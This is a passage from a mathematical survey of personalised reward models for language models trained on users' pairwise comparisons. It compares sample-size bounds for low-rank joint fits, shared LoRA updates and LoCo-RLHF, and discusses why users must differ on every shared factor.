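In the example, this is $5\times 1.1=5.5$ comparisons per user. Five are for the user's own weights, and the other 0.5 is the user's share of the comparisons needed to learn the items. With 100 users the figure would be 55, and with a million users barely above 5. Counting equations, as in the previous section, also gives 5.5, since only a user's comparisons beyond the fifth constrain the shared factors.

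But 5.5 comparisons per user would not give good predictions. The sample size includes the square of the logarithm, which multiplies the figure by about 87 and gives roughly 480 comparisons per user before constants. A useful bound on the excess loss also requires more comparisons. A guarantee that the excess loss is below 1 is worthless, because assigning 50 per cent to every choice already gives a loss of 0.69. If we ignore the constants and the logarithm and set $\tau=r$, lowering the bound to 0.1 takes 550 comparisons per user.

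The joint fit still needs far fewer comparisons than separate fits. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier results showing that learning a single ranking of $n$ items requires at least on the order of $n$ comparisons, and that on the order of $n\log n$ random ones suffice. For 1,000 items, these are about 1,000 and 6,900, compared with 5.5 and 480 for the joint fit.

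Without a limit on individual rewards, the guarantee improves more slowly as data grows. Four times as much data halves the guaranteed excess loss in *Preference Completion*. In the 2014 result, which does limit individual rewards, the same increase cuts the bound on the rewards' mean squared error to a quarter, and the excess log-loss is at most proportional to that error.

### What an average can hide

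The average loss can be small even if the errors for some users are large. If the loss were higher by 1 for 100 of the 10,000 users, the average would rise by only 0.01. Wu and colleagues similarly point out that it is unclear from the 2014 bound how accurate the estimate is for each user.

The average also gives every pair of items the same importance. A list of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, but only 45 lie within a user's top ten, and those 45 matter far more for recommendations. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) point out in *Low Rank for Rank* that one badly estimated score near the cut-off can change which items belong in the top group. They use the nuclear-norm estimate only as a starting point. They then hold one side's factors fixed and use fresh parts of the data to re-estimate each row or column of the matrix separately, with only $r$ unknowns at a time. This bounds the largest error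 in any entry.

Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, also bound the largest error in a user-by-item matrix. They fit the choice probabilities by least squares and put the nuclear-norm penalty on the matrix of probabilities instead of the matrix of rewards. Unlike a bound on the average error over all users, their bound can support statements about an individual user's ranking.

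### Who compares what

The results also assume different ways of collecting data:

| | Each user's data | How the items are chosen | Error in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* | Comparisons | Independent random draws of a user and a pair | Rewards, root mean square |
| *Preference Completion* | Comparisons | Every user and pair has its own probability, but no user sees any item too often | Average excess loss |
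| Oh and colleagues | One complete ranking of $k$ items | At random, with repeats allowed | Rewards, root mean square |
| Negahban and colleagues | Comparisons | Some pairs are more likely than others, and some never occur | Rewards, weighted by how often items are compared |

Oh and colleagues find that $k$ must grow like $r(1+n/N)$, again up to logarithms and the factor for the size of the rewards. The formula resembles the one for comparisons, but ranking $k$ items takes $k-1$ successive choices, and their theorem applies only when $k \ge 24$. Ranking 24 films is much more work than answering 5.5 comparisons. Their matching lower bound covers only lists with at least as many items as users, so it does not apply to the example.

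Negahban and colleagues show that the choice of pairs matters too. They simulated 300 users and 300 items under several designs. In one, users could compare any two items. In another, the items were arranged in a line and users compared only neighbours. When average rewards drifted along the line, the second design gave much larger errors, because estimating the difference between the two ends means adding up many small, noisy differences between neighbours. According to their analysis, comparing every item with one central item should work almost as well as comparing all pairs.

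### A large-scale version and its test on film ratings

Solving the convex problem directly would mean handling a matrix with one entry for each user-item pair. For the Netflix dataset of film ratings, with 480,000 users and 17,000 films, that is about 8 billion entries. *Preference Completion* therefore includes a second algorithm, AltSVM, which writes the matrix as $UV^{\top}$ and stores only $r$ numbers for each user and each item. It replaces the nuclear norm with a penalty on the squared entries of $U$ and $V$. This substitution is valid because the nuclear norm equals the smallest value of $\tfrac12(\|U\|_F^2+\|V\|_F^2)$ over all such factorisations, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries.

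AltSVM alternates between fitting the users' weights and fitting the items. With the items fixed, finding each user's $r$ weights is a small classification problem that can be solved separately from the other users'. When the weights are fixed instead, fitting the items is one large problem. A run took 111 seconds on 16 processor cores, compared with 963 seconds on one. But the problem is no longer convex, so the algorithm may miss the best solution, and the bounds above do not apply to it.

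The researchers gave the algorithm 20, 50 or 100 ratings from each user and turned every pair of unequal ratings into a comparison. They then scored the ten films that it ranked highest among those held back for testing. The measure, NDCG@10, is 1 for a perfect list and gives the top places more weight. The last column is for a single ranking shared by all users:

| Dataset | Ratings per user | AltSVM, all pairs | AltSVM, as many pairs as ratings | One shared ranking |
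|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 20 | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| | 50 | 0.771 | 0.739 | 0.750 |
| | 100 | 0.790 | 0.751 | 0.748 |
| MovieLens 10M | 20 | 0.706 | 0.705 | 0.726 |
| | 50 | 0.751 | 0.721 | 0.718 |
| | 100 | 0.769 | 0.725 | 0.710 |
| Netflix | 20 | 0.713 | 0.682 | 0.761 |
| | 50 | 0.764 | 0.711 | 0.764 |
| | 100 | 0.801 | 0.739 | 0.766 |

With 20 ratings per user, the shared ranking was better than personal rankings on all three datasets, even though 20 ratings can yield up to 190 comparisons. Personal rankings were clearly better with 100 ratings.

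The fourth column is closer to the situation of someone who collects comparisons directly. Here AltSVM received only the 20, 50 or 100 comparisons per user with the largest gaps in ratings. Even with 100, it did worse than the shared ranking on Netflix and only slightly better on MovieLens 1M. The test was probably unfair to AltSVM, because the shared ranking seems to have used all the pairs. Still, these results give no reason to expect that five or six comparisons per user would be enough to rank films usefully for each person.

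### Why this does not work for new text

The main obstacle for language models is that they usually write a new response each time, and each response would need its own column in the matrix. Users also compare responses only within a prompt, but this is a lesser obstacle. Negahban and colleagues study the same restriction with cars and phones, where users never compare a car with a phone. A joint fit can still use a person's taste in cars to learn their taste in phones. With $G$ groups of equal size, their bounds are worse by a factor of $\sqrt G$ for separate fits than for a joint fit. In a simulation with 360 users and 360 items, the error of the joint fit stayed roughly level as the number of groups grew. The error of the separate fits rose, but more slowly than the bounds predict.

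The obstacle is that the list grows with the data. Suppose each comparison uses two responses that no other user sees. The difference between their factor scores adds $r$ unknowns, and the user's choice adds one bit. With $m$ comparisons from each of $N$ users, there are about $r(N+Nm)$ unknowns, so the earlier count requires $m\ge r(1+m)$, which is impossible even with a single factor.

A developer could instead show each pair of responses to $s$ different users. The requirement becomes $m\ge r(1+m/s)$, which can hold only if $s$ is greater than $r$. With five factors, each user must make at least 10 comparisons if ten users see each pair, and at least 30 if six do, ignoring constants and logarithms. This would let us estimate users' rewards for the responses in the dataset. But a reward model also has to score responses that the language model has not yet written, which have no column in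 the matrix.

A fixed list is still useful when the items are language models instead of responses. Li and colleagues analyse LM Arena votes with a matrix of ten task categories and thirty models, and report that sharing information across tasks identifies the best models more accurately when votes are scarce. Replacing the tasks with individual users would be harder, because a model with $r$ factors always needs more than $r$ comparisons per user. The January 2024 LM Arena data has fewer than three votes per user on average, so it could support at most two factors.

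Features solve the problem for responses, because the factor scores become $B^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, which we can calculate for any text once we know $B$. The items then contribute $dr$ unknowns, however many responses the users see, and the count per user becomes $r(1+d/N)$. With 4,096 features, 10,000 users and five factors, this is about 7 comparisons. However, an error bound for this model must also account for how much the features of the compared responses vary.

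## Estimating the shared basis from all users at once

With features, every comparison carries information about the same $d$-by-$r$ matrix $B$, whoever made it. The most direct way to use all of it is to fit $B$ and every user's weights together. Suppose user $u$'s $i$-th comparison has the feature difference $\Delta_{ui}$, and $y_{ui}$ is 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 otherwise. Joint maximum likelihood then minimises

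$$\sum_{u=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\delta_{ui}}\big)-y_{ui}\,\delta_{ui}\Big],\qquad \delta_{ui}=\Delta_{ui}\cdot Bw_u .$$

This is the logistic loss from the previous section, but the rank is now fixed at $r$ instead of being encouraged by a penalty.

### Why a good fit implies small errors

Consider one wrong candidate, meaning a basis and a set of weights that give reward differences $\delta_{ui}$ where the true ones are $\delta^*_{ui}$. It can beat the truth only if it makes the observed answers at least as probable. If all rewards lie between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the chance of this is at most

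$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\psi(2\alpha)}{8}\sum_{u,i}(\delta_{ui}-\delta^*_{ui})^2\Big),\qquad \psi(z)=\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

To see why, take the ratio of the candidate's likelihood to the true one. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this ratio reaches 1 is at most the expected value of its square root. With $A(\delta)=\log(1+e^\delta)$, that expected value for a single comparison is

$$\exp\Big(A\big(\tfrac{\delta+\delta^*}{2}\big)-\tfrac12A(\delta)-\tfrac12A(\delta^*)\Big).$$

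The second derivative of $A$ is $\psi$, which is at least $\psi(2\alpha)$ for the reward differences allowed here. So the value of $A$ at the midpoint of $\delta$ and $\delta^*$ is at least $\psi(2\alpha)(\delta-\delta^*)^2/8$ below the average of its values at those two points. Multiplying over all comparisons gives the bound.

The curvature is 0.25 at a reward difference of 0, 0.105 at 2 and 0.0025 at 6. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 therefore multiplies the data the bound requires by about 43, and for large $\alpha$ the requirement grows like $e^{2\alpha}$. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) suggests normalising or clipping the features to enforce a bound. This limits what the model can express, but people may still have stronger preferences than it allows. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) uses the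 same curvature to show that, for any convex class of bounded rewards, a small excess loss implies small errors in reward differences. Low-rank rewards do not form a convex class, but the argument above holds without convexity because the true rewards are assumed to be among the candidates.

So far we have ruled out one candidate. If there are $M$ of them, the chance that any candidate with an average squared error of at least $\varepsilon^2$ beats the truth is at most $M\exp(-\psi(2\alpha)Nm\varepsilon^2/8)$. This falls below a chosen failure probability $q$ once

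$$\varepsilon^2\;\ge\;\frac{8\,\log(M/q)}{\psi(2\alpha)\,Nm}.$$

There are infinitely many low-rank models, but we can round each free number to one of $K$ values with little effect on the rewards. A basis and $N$ sets of weights involve about $dr+Nr$ free numbers, so $\log M$ is about $(dr+Nr)\log K$. Up to constants and logarithms, the average squared error per user is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{\psi(2\alpha)}\cdot\frac{dr+Nr}{Nm}\;=\;\frac{1}{\psi(2\alpha)}\cdot\frac{rd/N+r}{m}.$$

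Separate fits have $Nd$ free numbers, and the same argument gives $d/m$ in place of the last fraction.

Park and colleagues prove a version of this for new pairs drawn from the same distribution as the compared ones. They first bound the error in the choice probabilities and then convert it into an error in rewards, which gives a factor of $1/\psi(2\alpha)^2$ instead of $1/\psi(2\alpha)$. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) instead starts from the slope of the loss at the true rewards. This slope would be zero with unlimited data, so any slope in a finite dataset is sampling noise. The loss's curvature limits how far this noise can move the fit.

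### More users or more comparisons

With 1,000 features, 5 factors and 500 users who each make 50 comparisons, the joint fit has about 7,500 unknowns and separate fits have 500,000. The dataset holds 25,000 comparisons, so the fraction in the bound is 0.3 for the joint fit and 20 for separate fits.

These figures are bounds on the error, and they are useful mainly for comparing the two methods. If $\alpha$ is 1, no squared error can exceed 16, so a bound of 20 is uninformative. The usual large-sample approximation for maximum likelihood divides 0.3 by the curvature, which gives a squared error between 1.2 and 2.9. That is not much better than predicting indifference on every pair, which has a squared error of at most 4. By the same approximation, reducing the typical error in a reward difference to 0.5 would take between 240 and 570 comparisons per user.

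We can split the fraction into $rd/(Nm)$, the cost of learning the basis, and $r/m$, the cost of learning a user's own weights:

| Users | Comparisons per user | Basis | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.102 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

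Adding users reduces the first error term but not the second. The two terms are equal when there are as many users as features, whatever the rank, so recruiting far more users than that helps existing users very little. With 50 comparisons per user, an error of 0.1 remains even with an unlimited number of users.

The error from estimating the basis depends only on the total number of comparisons. With 250,000 comparisons, the total error is 0.12 if they come from 5,000 users and 0.03 if they come from 500 users who each answer ten times as many. Asking fewer people more questions is therefore better for predicting the choices of people already in the dataset. But a basis learned from a handful of people may lack factors that matter to others, so a developer who wants to serve new users has a reason to recruit more widely.

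### From the average user to each user

As with a fixed list, the average error can be small even when some users have large errors. One user here could have an error of 150 if the other 499 had none, so the guarantee for any single user is worse than the 20 from a separate fit. To improve it, we need to use the fact that all users share the same subspace.

Let $\Theta^*$ be the $d$-by-$N$ matrix of the users' true vectors and $\hat\Theta$ its estimate, and let $B$ have orthonormal columns. The largest angle $\omega$ between the true and estimated subspaces measures how much of a true reward the estimated basis can miss. The estimated basis can express every user's reward if $\omega$ is zero, but if $\omega$ is 90 degrees, some combination of the true factors is orthogonal to the estimated subspace.

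Let $\hat P$ be the projection onto the estimated subspace. Every column of $\hat\Theta$ lies in this subspace, so

$$(I-\hat P)\,\Theta^*=(I-\hat P)(\Theta^*-\hat\Theta).$$

The part of the true rewards that the basis misses therefore cannot be larger than the total estimation error. It follows that

$$\sin^2\omega\;\le\;\frac{\|\hat\Theta-\Theta^*\|_F^2}{\sigma_r^2(W)},$$

where $W$ is the $r$-by-$N$ matrix of the users' true weights. Its smallest singular value, $\sigma_r(W)$, shows how strongly the users differ in the direction where they differ least from zero. If the weights have length 1 and spread evenly over the factors, $\sigma_r^2(W)$ is $N/r$.

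Suppose also that the compared pairs have variance 1 in every feature direction. The numerator is then $N$ times the average squared error, so $\sin^2\omega$ is at most $r$ times that average. If the variance were smaller in some direction, we would have to divide this bound by the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, as in the earlier coverage condition.

Once we have the estimated basis, each user's fitted weights are simply the ones that best explain that user's own comparisons. The user's squared error has one part due to the wrong subspace and another due to the $r$ estimated weights, for a total of about

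$$r\cdot\frac{rd/N+r}{m}+\frac{r}{m}.$$

In the example this is 1.6, compared with 0.3 for the average user and 20 for separate fits. But the angle accounts for 1.5 of the 1.6. Since $\sin^2\omega$ is at most 1, this argument can't show that the subspace is even roughly right with only 50 comparisons per user.

The angle bound also doesn't go to zero as the number of users grows. It approaches $r^2/m$, or 0.5 here, because it counts the errors in all the users' weights as if they could distort the basis. This may be partly a weakness of the proof. But maximum likelihood can keep a systematic error no matter how many users are added, because each new user adds new unknowns. Statisticians call this the incidental-parameter problem. Collecting more comparisons per user reduces the error.

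### Guarantees for personalised policies

Park and colleagues turn this argument into a guarantee about the responses that each user receives. In their model, $r_u(x,y)=g(\phi(x,y))\cdot w_u$, where the representation $g$ maps the $d$ features to $r$ numbers and belongs to a class that the developer chooses. The linear case is $g(\phi)=B^{\top}\phi$. Rewards lie between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and each user compares $m$ pairs drawn independently from a common distribution. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

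- Every user's true reward has this form for some $g$ in the class, with weights of length at most $b$.
- The users are diverse, in the sense that $\sigma_r^2(W)$ is at least a constant times $N/r$.
- The representation is unique up to rotation or reflection. If two representations, with equally diverse weights, give rewards whose mean squared difference is at most $\epsilon$, then some orthonormal matrix $P$ brings $g$ and $Pg'$ within a squared distance of $c\,r\epsilon/b$ on every text.
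- Above some sample size $m_0$, the empirical covariances of the representations' differences are within 10 per cent of the true ones for all pairs of representations in the class at once.

The algorithm maximises the joint likelihood and then forms a confidence set of rewards close to the fit. For each user, it picks the policy $\hat\pi_u$ with the highest worst-case reward over this set, measured relative to a reference policy. This pessimistic approach, taken from offline reinforcement learning, avoids responses that look good only because there is little data on them.

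Let $J_u(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ for user $u$, and let $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ be any policy we want to compare with, such as the user's best one. For any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-q$, every user satisfies

$$J_u(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J_u(\hat\pi_u)\le\sqrt{c\,C_u^2\left(\frac{r\,\xi^2\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N/q)}{\eta^2Nm}+\frac{\xi^2\,(r+\log(N/q))}{\eta^2m}+\lambda b^2\right)} .$$

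Here $\mathcal N$ is the bracketing number, a rigorous version of the count $M$ above. The coefficient $C_u$ measures coverage by comparing the possible reward error on the target policy's responses with the typical error on the compared pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, $\xi$ is at most 1, $\eta$ is $\psi(2\alpha)$ and $\kappa$ is $1/\psi(2\alpha)$. (The paper also gives $\kappa=\eta$ for this case, which contradicts its definition of $\kappa$.) The first term therefore contributes a factor of $1/\psi(2\alpha)^2$ to the bound, even after the square root. This factor is about 91 for $\alpha=1$ and 164,000 for $\alpha=3$.

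In the linear case, $\log\mathcal N$ is of order $(dr+Nr)\log(\alpha Nm/q)$. If we ignore constants, logarithms and $\lambda b^2$, the squared gap is then $C_u^2$ times the per-user expression we derived above. The same bound holds for a newcomer, with $\log(1/q)$ in place of $\log(N/q)$.

The fourth assumption is demanding because the proof applies it to each user's own comparisons, and for linear representations $m_0$ is of order $d$ up to logarithms. Each user in the example would therefore need roughly 1,000 comparisons instead of 50. With that many, separate fits already have a fraction of $d/m=1$, compared with 0.08 for the joint fit's guarantee to each user. The theorem shows that sharing makes estimates more accurate for users who have supplied enough data for a separate fit, but not that users can supply much less. A proof could probably avoid this requirement by using one part of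 the data to estimate the basis and another to estimate the weights, because only the covariance for one fixed basis would then have to be accurate.

Another theorem by Park and colleagues needs only the first of the four assumptions to bound the gap averaged over users. The bound is a constant times $C_{\max}\,\kappa\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/q)/(Nm)}$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest coverage coefficient of any user. Low rank alone therefore reduces the average error, but the other assumptions are needed to extend the benefit to every user.

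Their lower bound shows that some error from learning a user's weights is unavoidable. For $r>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and $m$ at least a constant times $r\Lambda^2$, there is a representation for which no method can guarantee any user a gap below a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{r/m}$ on all problems with coverage coefficients up to $\Lambda$. This bound does not depend on the number of users. In the linear case, the upper bound for many users is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt r$, and Park and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove this factor.

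### Sharing an update to the whole reward model

The models so far keep the features fixed, but developers often adjust the language model that produces them as well. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to do this cheaply. It freezes the original weight matrices and learns a low-rank matrix to add to each. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, give user $u$ the update

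$$\Delta\Theta_u=B\,W_u,$$

where $B$ is a $d_1$-by-$r$ matrix common to all users and $W_u$ is an $r$-by-$d_2$ matrix of the user's own. Placing all the users' updates side by side gives a $d_1$-by-$Nd_2$ matrix of rank at most $r$. With $d_2=1$ and a linear reward, this is the earlier model, apart from the starting parameters.

The larger model has many more personal unknowns. For a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, 500 users and rank 5, the counts are:

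| | Unknowns |
|---|---|
| Separate full updates | 8.4 billion |
| Separate low-rank updates | 20.5 million |
| Low-rank updates with a shared $B$ | 10.3 million |

Most of the saving comes from using low-rank updates. Sharing $B$ only halves the number of remaining unknowns, because each user still has 20,480 in $W_u$.

In return, the theory allows the users' true updates to be only approximately low-rank. Let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ be the singular values of the stacked true updates, and define $\nu=\sigma_r^2/N$ and $\Sigma_{\text{tail}}=\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2$. With probability at least $1-q$, the gap for user $u$ is at most

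$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N'/q)}{Nm\nu}+\frac{rd_2+\log(N/q)}{m}+\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_{\text{tail}}}{N}}+b_u}\,.$$

The logarithm of the bracketing number $\mathcal N'$ is of order $r(d_1+Nd_2)\log(Nm/q)$. The last two terms come from approximation error, and $b_u$ is the squared distance between the user's true update and its best rank-$r$ approximation within the stack. For a user with very unusual tastes, $b_u$ can be large no matter how much data there is. The average over users needs no separate $b_u$ term.

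A large $\nu$ requires users to vary strongly in all $r$ shared directions, as in Park and colleagues' diversity assumption. Liu and colleagues instead describe a large $\nu$ as a sign of low diversity, but if all users had the same update direction, $\sigma_2$ would be zero and so would $\nu$ for any rank above 1.

The theorem assumes that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in rewards, and that empirical reward differences are close to their expected values. These conditions do not guarantee that the subspace is recoverable, because a reward function that ignored its parameters would satisfy them, and no comparisons could reveal its subspace. Recovering the subspace also requires that different parameters give noticeably different rewards on the compared pairs.

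Liu and colleagues experimented with data from the five most active annotators of a dataset of Reddit summaries, each with 5,373 training comparisons. The best shared version predicted 74.65 per cent of test choices with Llama-3 8B and 66.93 per cent with GPT-J 6B, while the best previous methods reached 73.25 and 66.13 per cent. With 6,190 test comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the second difference in particular could be due to chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about users with few comparisons, since these five had thousands each.

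### When the system knows something about the user

Lee and colleagues avoid separate unknowns for each user by predicting the weights from observed facts, such as age, education or answers to a survey. If $z_u$ is a vector of $d_z$ such facts, their model, LoCo-RLHF, is

$$\theta_u=B\,w_u,\qquad w_u=A\,z_u,$$

with an unknown $r$-by-$d_z$ matrix $A$ common to all users. The product $BA$ has about $(d+d_z)r$ unknowns, however many users there are.

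Their theorem bounds the gap for the learned policy by a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{(d+d_z)\,r+\log(1/q)}{Nm}},$$

where $C^*$ is another coverage coefficient. The bound averages over the population of users for whom the policy is meant. It assumes that features, contexts and parameters are bounded, and that the combinations of user facts and feature differences vary in every direction. If people with different backgrounds see pairs drawn in the same way, it is enough for the facts and the feature differences each to vary in every direction.

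With 20 facts per user, the main fraction in the example is 0.204. It stays at 0.204 if the 25,000 comparisons come from 25,000 different people, while the general model's fraction rises to 5.2. One comparison per person can be enough because everyone's answers help estimate the same matrix $A$. Someone who has made no comparisons can also get a personal reward.

But this model assigns the same reward to any two people with the same recorded facts. If two retired teachers disagree about whether a chatbot should joke, and the system has recorded nothing else about them, the model cannot distinguish them, however much data it has. The bound contains no term for this error because the theorem assumes that the facts explain all differences. At the other extreme, $z_u$ could identify the user, with one entry for each person. Then $d_z=N$, and the fraction becomes $(d+N)r/(Nm)$, as in the general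 joint fit. The multi-party model of Zhong and colleagues corresponds to facts that identify only the party.

Lee and colleagues tested the method with 20 facts, 29 features and true ranks of 1, 3 and 5, using between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. It beat two policies based on an unrestricted fit, though by less at higher ranks. They also used PersonalLLM, a benchmark with real prompts and model responses, but generated the user facts and the low-rank reward matrix themselves. The results therefore show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that people's backgrounds explain their preferences.

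The table gives the main fraction for each model, without constants, logarithms or coverage coefficients. For shared low-rank adaptation, the example assumes $d_2=1$, $\nu=1/r$ and no approximation error:

| Model | Main fraction | Example | What the saving requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | $d/m$ | 20 | No saving |
| Joint fit, average user | $(rd/N+r)/m$ | 0.3 | Exact low rank |
| Joint fit, each user (Park and colleagues) | $r(rd/N+r)/m+r/m$ | 1.6 | Also diverse users, a unique representation and $m\ge m_0$ |
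| Shared low-rank adaptation | $(rd_1/N+rd_2)/(m\nu)+rd_2/m$ | 1.6 | Approximate low rank |
| LoCo-RLHF | $(d+d_z)r/(Nm)$ | 0.204 | Recorded facts determine the weights |

### Finding the best fit in practice

The joint fit is hard to compute because the loss is not convex in $B$ and the weights together. With one feature and one factor, $B=w=1$ and $B=w=-1$ both give a reward coefficient of 1. Their midpoint, $B=w=0$, gives a coefficient of 0, which treats the user as indifferent to everything. A convex loss could not have two equally good solutions with a worse one halfway between. Alternating between fitting the basis and fitting the weights, as AltSVM does for a fixed list, may therefore miss the best joint fit.

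The policy guarantees of Park and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues assume the exact maximiser of the likelihood. The first derivation in this section shows that a slightly worse fit is also enough. If its total log-likelihood is $s$ below the maximum, the bound on the average squared error rises by at most $4s/(\psi(2\alpha)Nm)$. But a developer who doesn't know the maximum cannot calculate $s$.

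Liu and colleagues train their model with AdamW, a standard gradient method, from three starting points. One sets the shared matrix to zero and the personal matrices to random values. The other two first train a common update on everyone's data, for either two passes or 0.3 of a pass. Two passes worked best with GPT-J, and 0.3 of a pass worked best with Llama-3. Since the result depends on the starting point, at least some of these runs must have stopped short of the best fit or found different solutions.

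Negahban and colleagues named two open problems for a fixed list of items in 2017: finding a good starting point and analysing gradient descent from there. Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser (2025), in *Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data*, solve a simplified version of the second. They add a penalty that keeps the user and item factors at similar scales, and prove that the loss curves upwards around the true solution, except along rotations of the factors that leave the rewards unchanged. If their gradient method starts close enough to the true solution, each step reduces the error by at least a constant factor, even if each user compares only a few pairs.

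However, Sankagiri and colleagues assume that the algorithm receives exact choice probabilities instead of single answers, and that it is given a starting point. For ordinary ratings, the singular value decomposition of the partly filled table can provide a starting point, but they report that this does not work for comparisons. Their simulations suggest that a good starting point may not be necessary, though they have not proved this.

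Lee and colleagues allow noisy single answers. Their algorithm uses one part of the data to estimate the low-rank matrix by gradient descent on its two factors. It then rotates the remaining data to match the estimated subspaces and drops a block of parameters that would be zero if those subspaces were exact. This leaves a convex logistic regression with $(d+d_z)r-r^2$ unknowns. Dropping the block adds little error because its magnitude depends on the square of the error in the initial estimate.

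The first stage again needs a start near the truth, within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma_r}$, where $\sigma_r$ is here the smallest non-zero singular value of the true matrix. If $N_0$ comparisons go into this stage, the error of the estimated matrix is then at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1\,r\,\log((d+d_z)/q)}{\sigma_r\,N_0}}.$$

The number of features affects the bound through the constant as well as the logarithm. The theorem limits the total length of the feature vectors, so with more features, the weakest direction must have less variation and the constant must be larger.

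Formally, this result also covers the general joint fit, because the recorded facts about a user can be just the user's identity. Lee and colleagues suggest starting from the fit without a rank restriction, which here means fitting every user separately. With 1,000 features and 50 comparisons per user, each separate fit leaves at least 950 directions undetermined. Such a start could require about as much data as the low-rank model was meant to save.

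Gradient methods have stronger guarantees when the data are numerical rewards instead of comparisons. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) analyses one such method for tasks that share an $r$-dimensional representation. For a fixed noise level and accuracy, each stage needs on the order of $(d+r)r$ observations across all tasks, while estimating each task separately needs on the order of $d$ per task. But a numerical reward can contain much more information than one choice.

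For fixed lists, Li and colleagues don't need to be given a starting point, because they compute one by solving a convex nuclear-norm problem. They then refine it on fresh data, so they can treat the earlier estimates as fixed in the proof. The same approach seems natural for feature-based rewards, because the nuclear-norm problem remains convex when $\theta_u$ replaces a row of item scores. In the example, the matrix would have 500,000 entries, which a computer can handle easily, but Li and colleagues' guarantee does not cover feature-based rewards.

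## Why the users must differ from one another

The previous section's bound on the angle between the true and estimated subspaces has $\sigma_r^2(W)$ in its denominator. It therefore becomes useless if the users' weights leave some combination of factors almost unused. To see what this quantity measures, take the second-moment matrix of the weights,

$$G=\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^{N}w_uw_u^{\top}.$$

For a vector $v$ of length 1, $v^{\top}Gv$ is the average squared weight that users put on the combination of factors given by $v$. The smallest eigenvalue of $G$, $\nu=\sigma_r^2(W)/N$, is this average for the combination for which it is lowest. If $B$ has orthonormal columns and every user's weight vector has length 1, the $r$ eigenvalues of $G$ sum to 1, so $\nu$ is at most $1/r$.

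Users don't have to differ on every factor. The matrix contains squared weights, not squared deviations from the mean, so a factor that everybody values equally still contributes to it. Identical users give the largest possible value, $\nu=1$, when there is a single factor, but $\nu=0$ when there are two or more.

### A factor that only 1 per cent of users care about

Suppose there are two factors, accuracy and formality, and 500 users, of whom 99 per cent care only about accuracy and 1 per cent only about formality. There are 1,000 features, and each user makes 50 comparisons. The eigenvalues of $G$ are then 0.99 and 0.01, whereas both would be 0.5 if the users were split evenly.

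Of the 25,000 comparisons in the dataset, only the 250 made by the five formality users depend on the formality factor. This factor has 1,000 coefficients, so those comparisons could not determine it even if we knew which five users made them. It would take 2,000 users to get as many relevant comparisons as coefficients, compared with 40 users if half of them cared about formality.

We can also see who bears the error. Let $a_{\text{acc}}$ and $a_{\text{form}}$ be the squared lengths of the parts of the two factors that lie outside the estimated subspace. Both are between 0 and 1. If $e^2$ is the joint fit's average squared error, the argument behind the angle bound gives

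$$0.99\,a_{\text{acc}}+0.01\,a_{\text{form}}\;\le\;e^2 .$$

Without constants, the joint-fit bound gives $e^2=0.12$ here. For different shares of formality users, this implies:

| Formality users | Comparisons about formality | $\nu$ | Bound on $a_{\text{acc}}$ | Bound on $a_{\text{form}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,500 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 250 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 12 |

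As the minority shrinks, the guarantee for accuracy users improves, but the bound for formality users rises above 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

A developer who looks only at average performance would hardly notice that a model lacks the formality factor. Suppose the two responses in each pair always differ by one unit of reward for the user who compares them. A model with both factors then predicts 73.1 per cent of choices correctly, while one without the formality factor predicts 72.9 per cent, even though it does no better than chance for formality users.

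The smallest eigenvalue alone does not determine how the error is distributed across users. If every user cared mainly about accuracy and had a formality weight of 0.1 or −0.1, with both signs equally common, $\nu$ would again be 0.01. Missing the formality factor would then cause a small error for every user instead of missing a few users' preferences entirely.

It would help to recruit users so that 250 of the 500 care about formality, since the same number of comparisons would then give $\nu=0.5$. But the developer would have to know in advance that formality matters to some people and how to find them.

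### Where the condition comes from

The diversity condition comes from multi-task learning, where each task corresponds to a user here. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) explain in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* that in the extreme case where the tasks use only $r-1$ of the $r$ factors, the observations contain no information about the remaining factor, so nobody can recover it. They therefore assume that $\nu$ is positive.

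Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, require more, namely that $\nu$ is at least a constant times $1/r$. They study numerical outcomes with noise variance $s^2$ instead of comparisons. If $N$ users supply $m$ observations each and a newcomer supplies $m'$, the newcomer's expected excess squared error is at most a constant times

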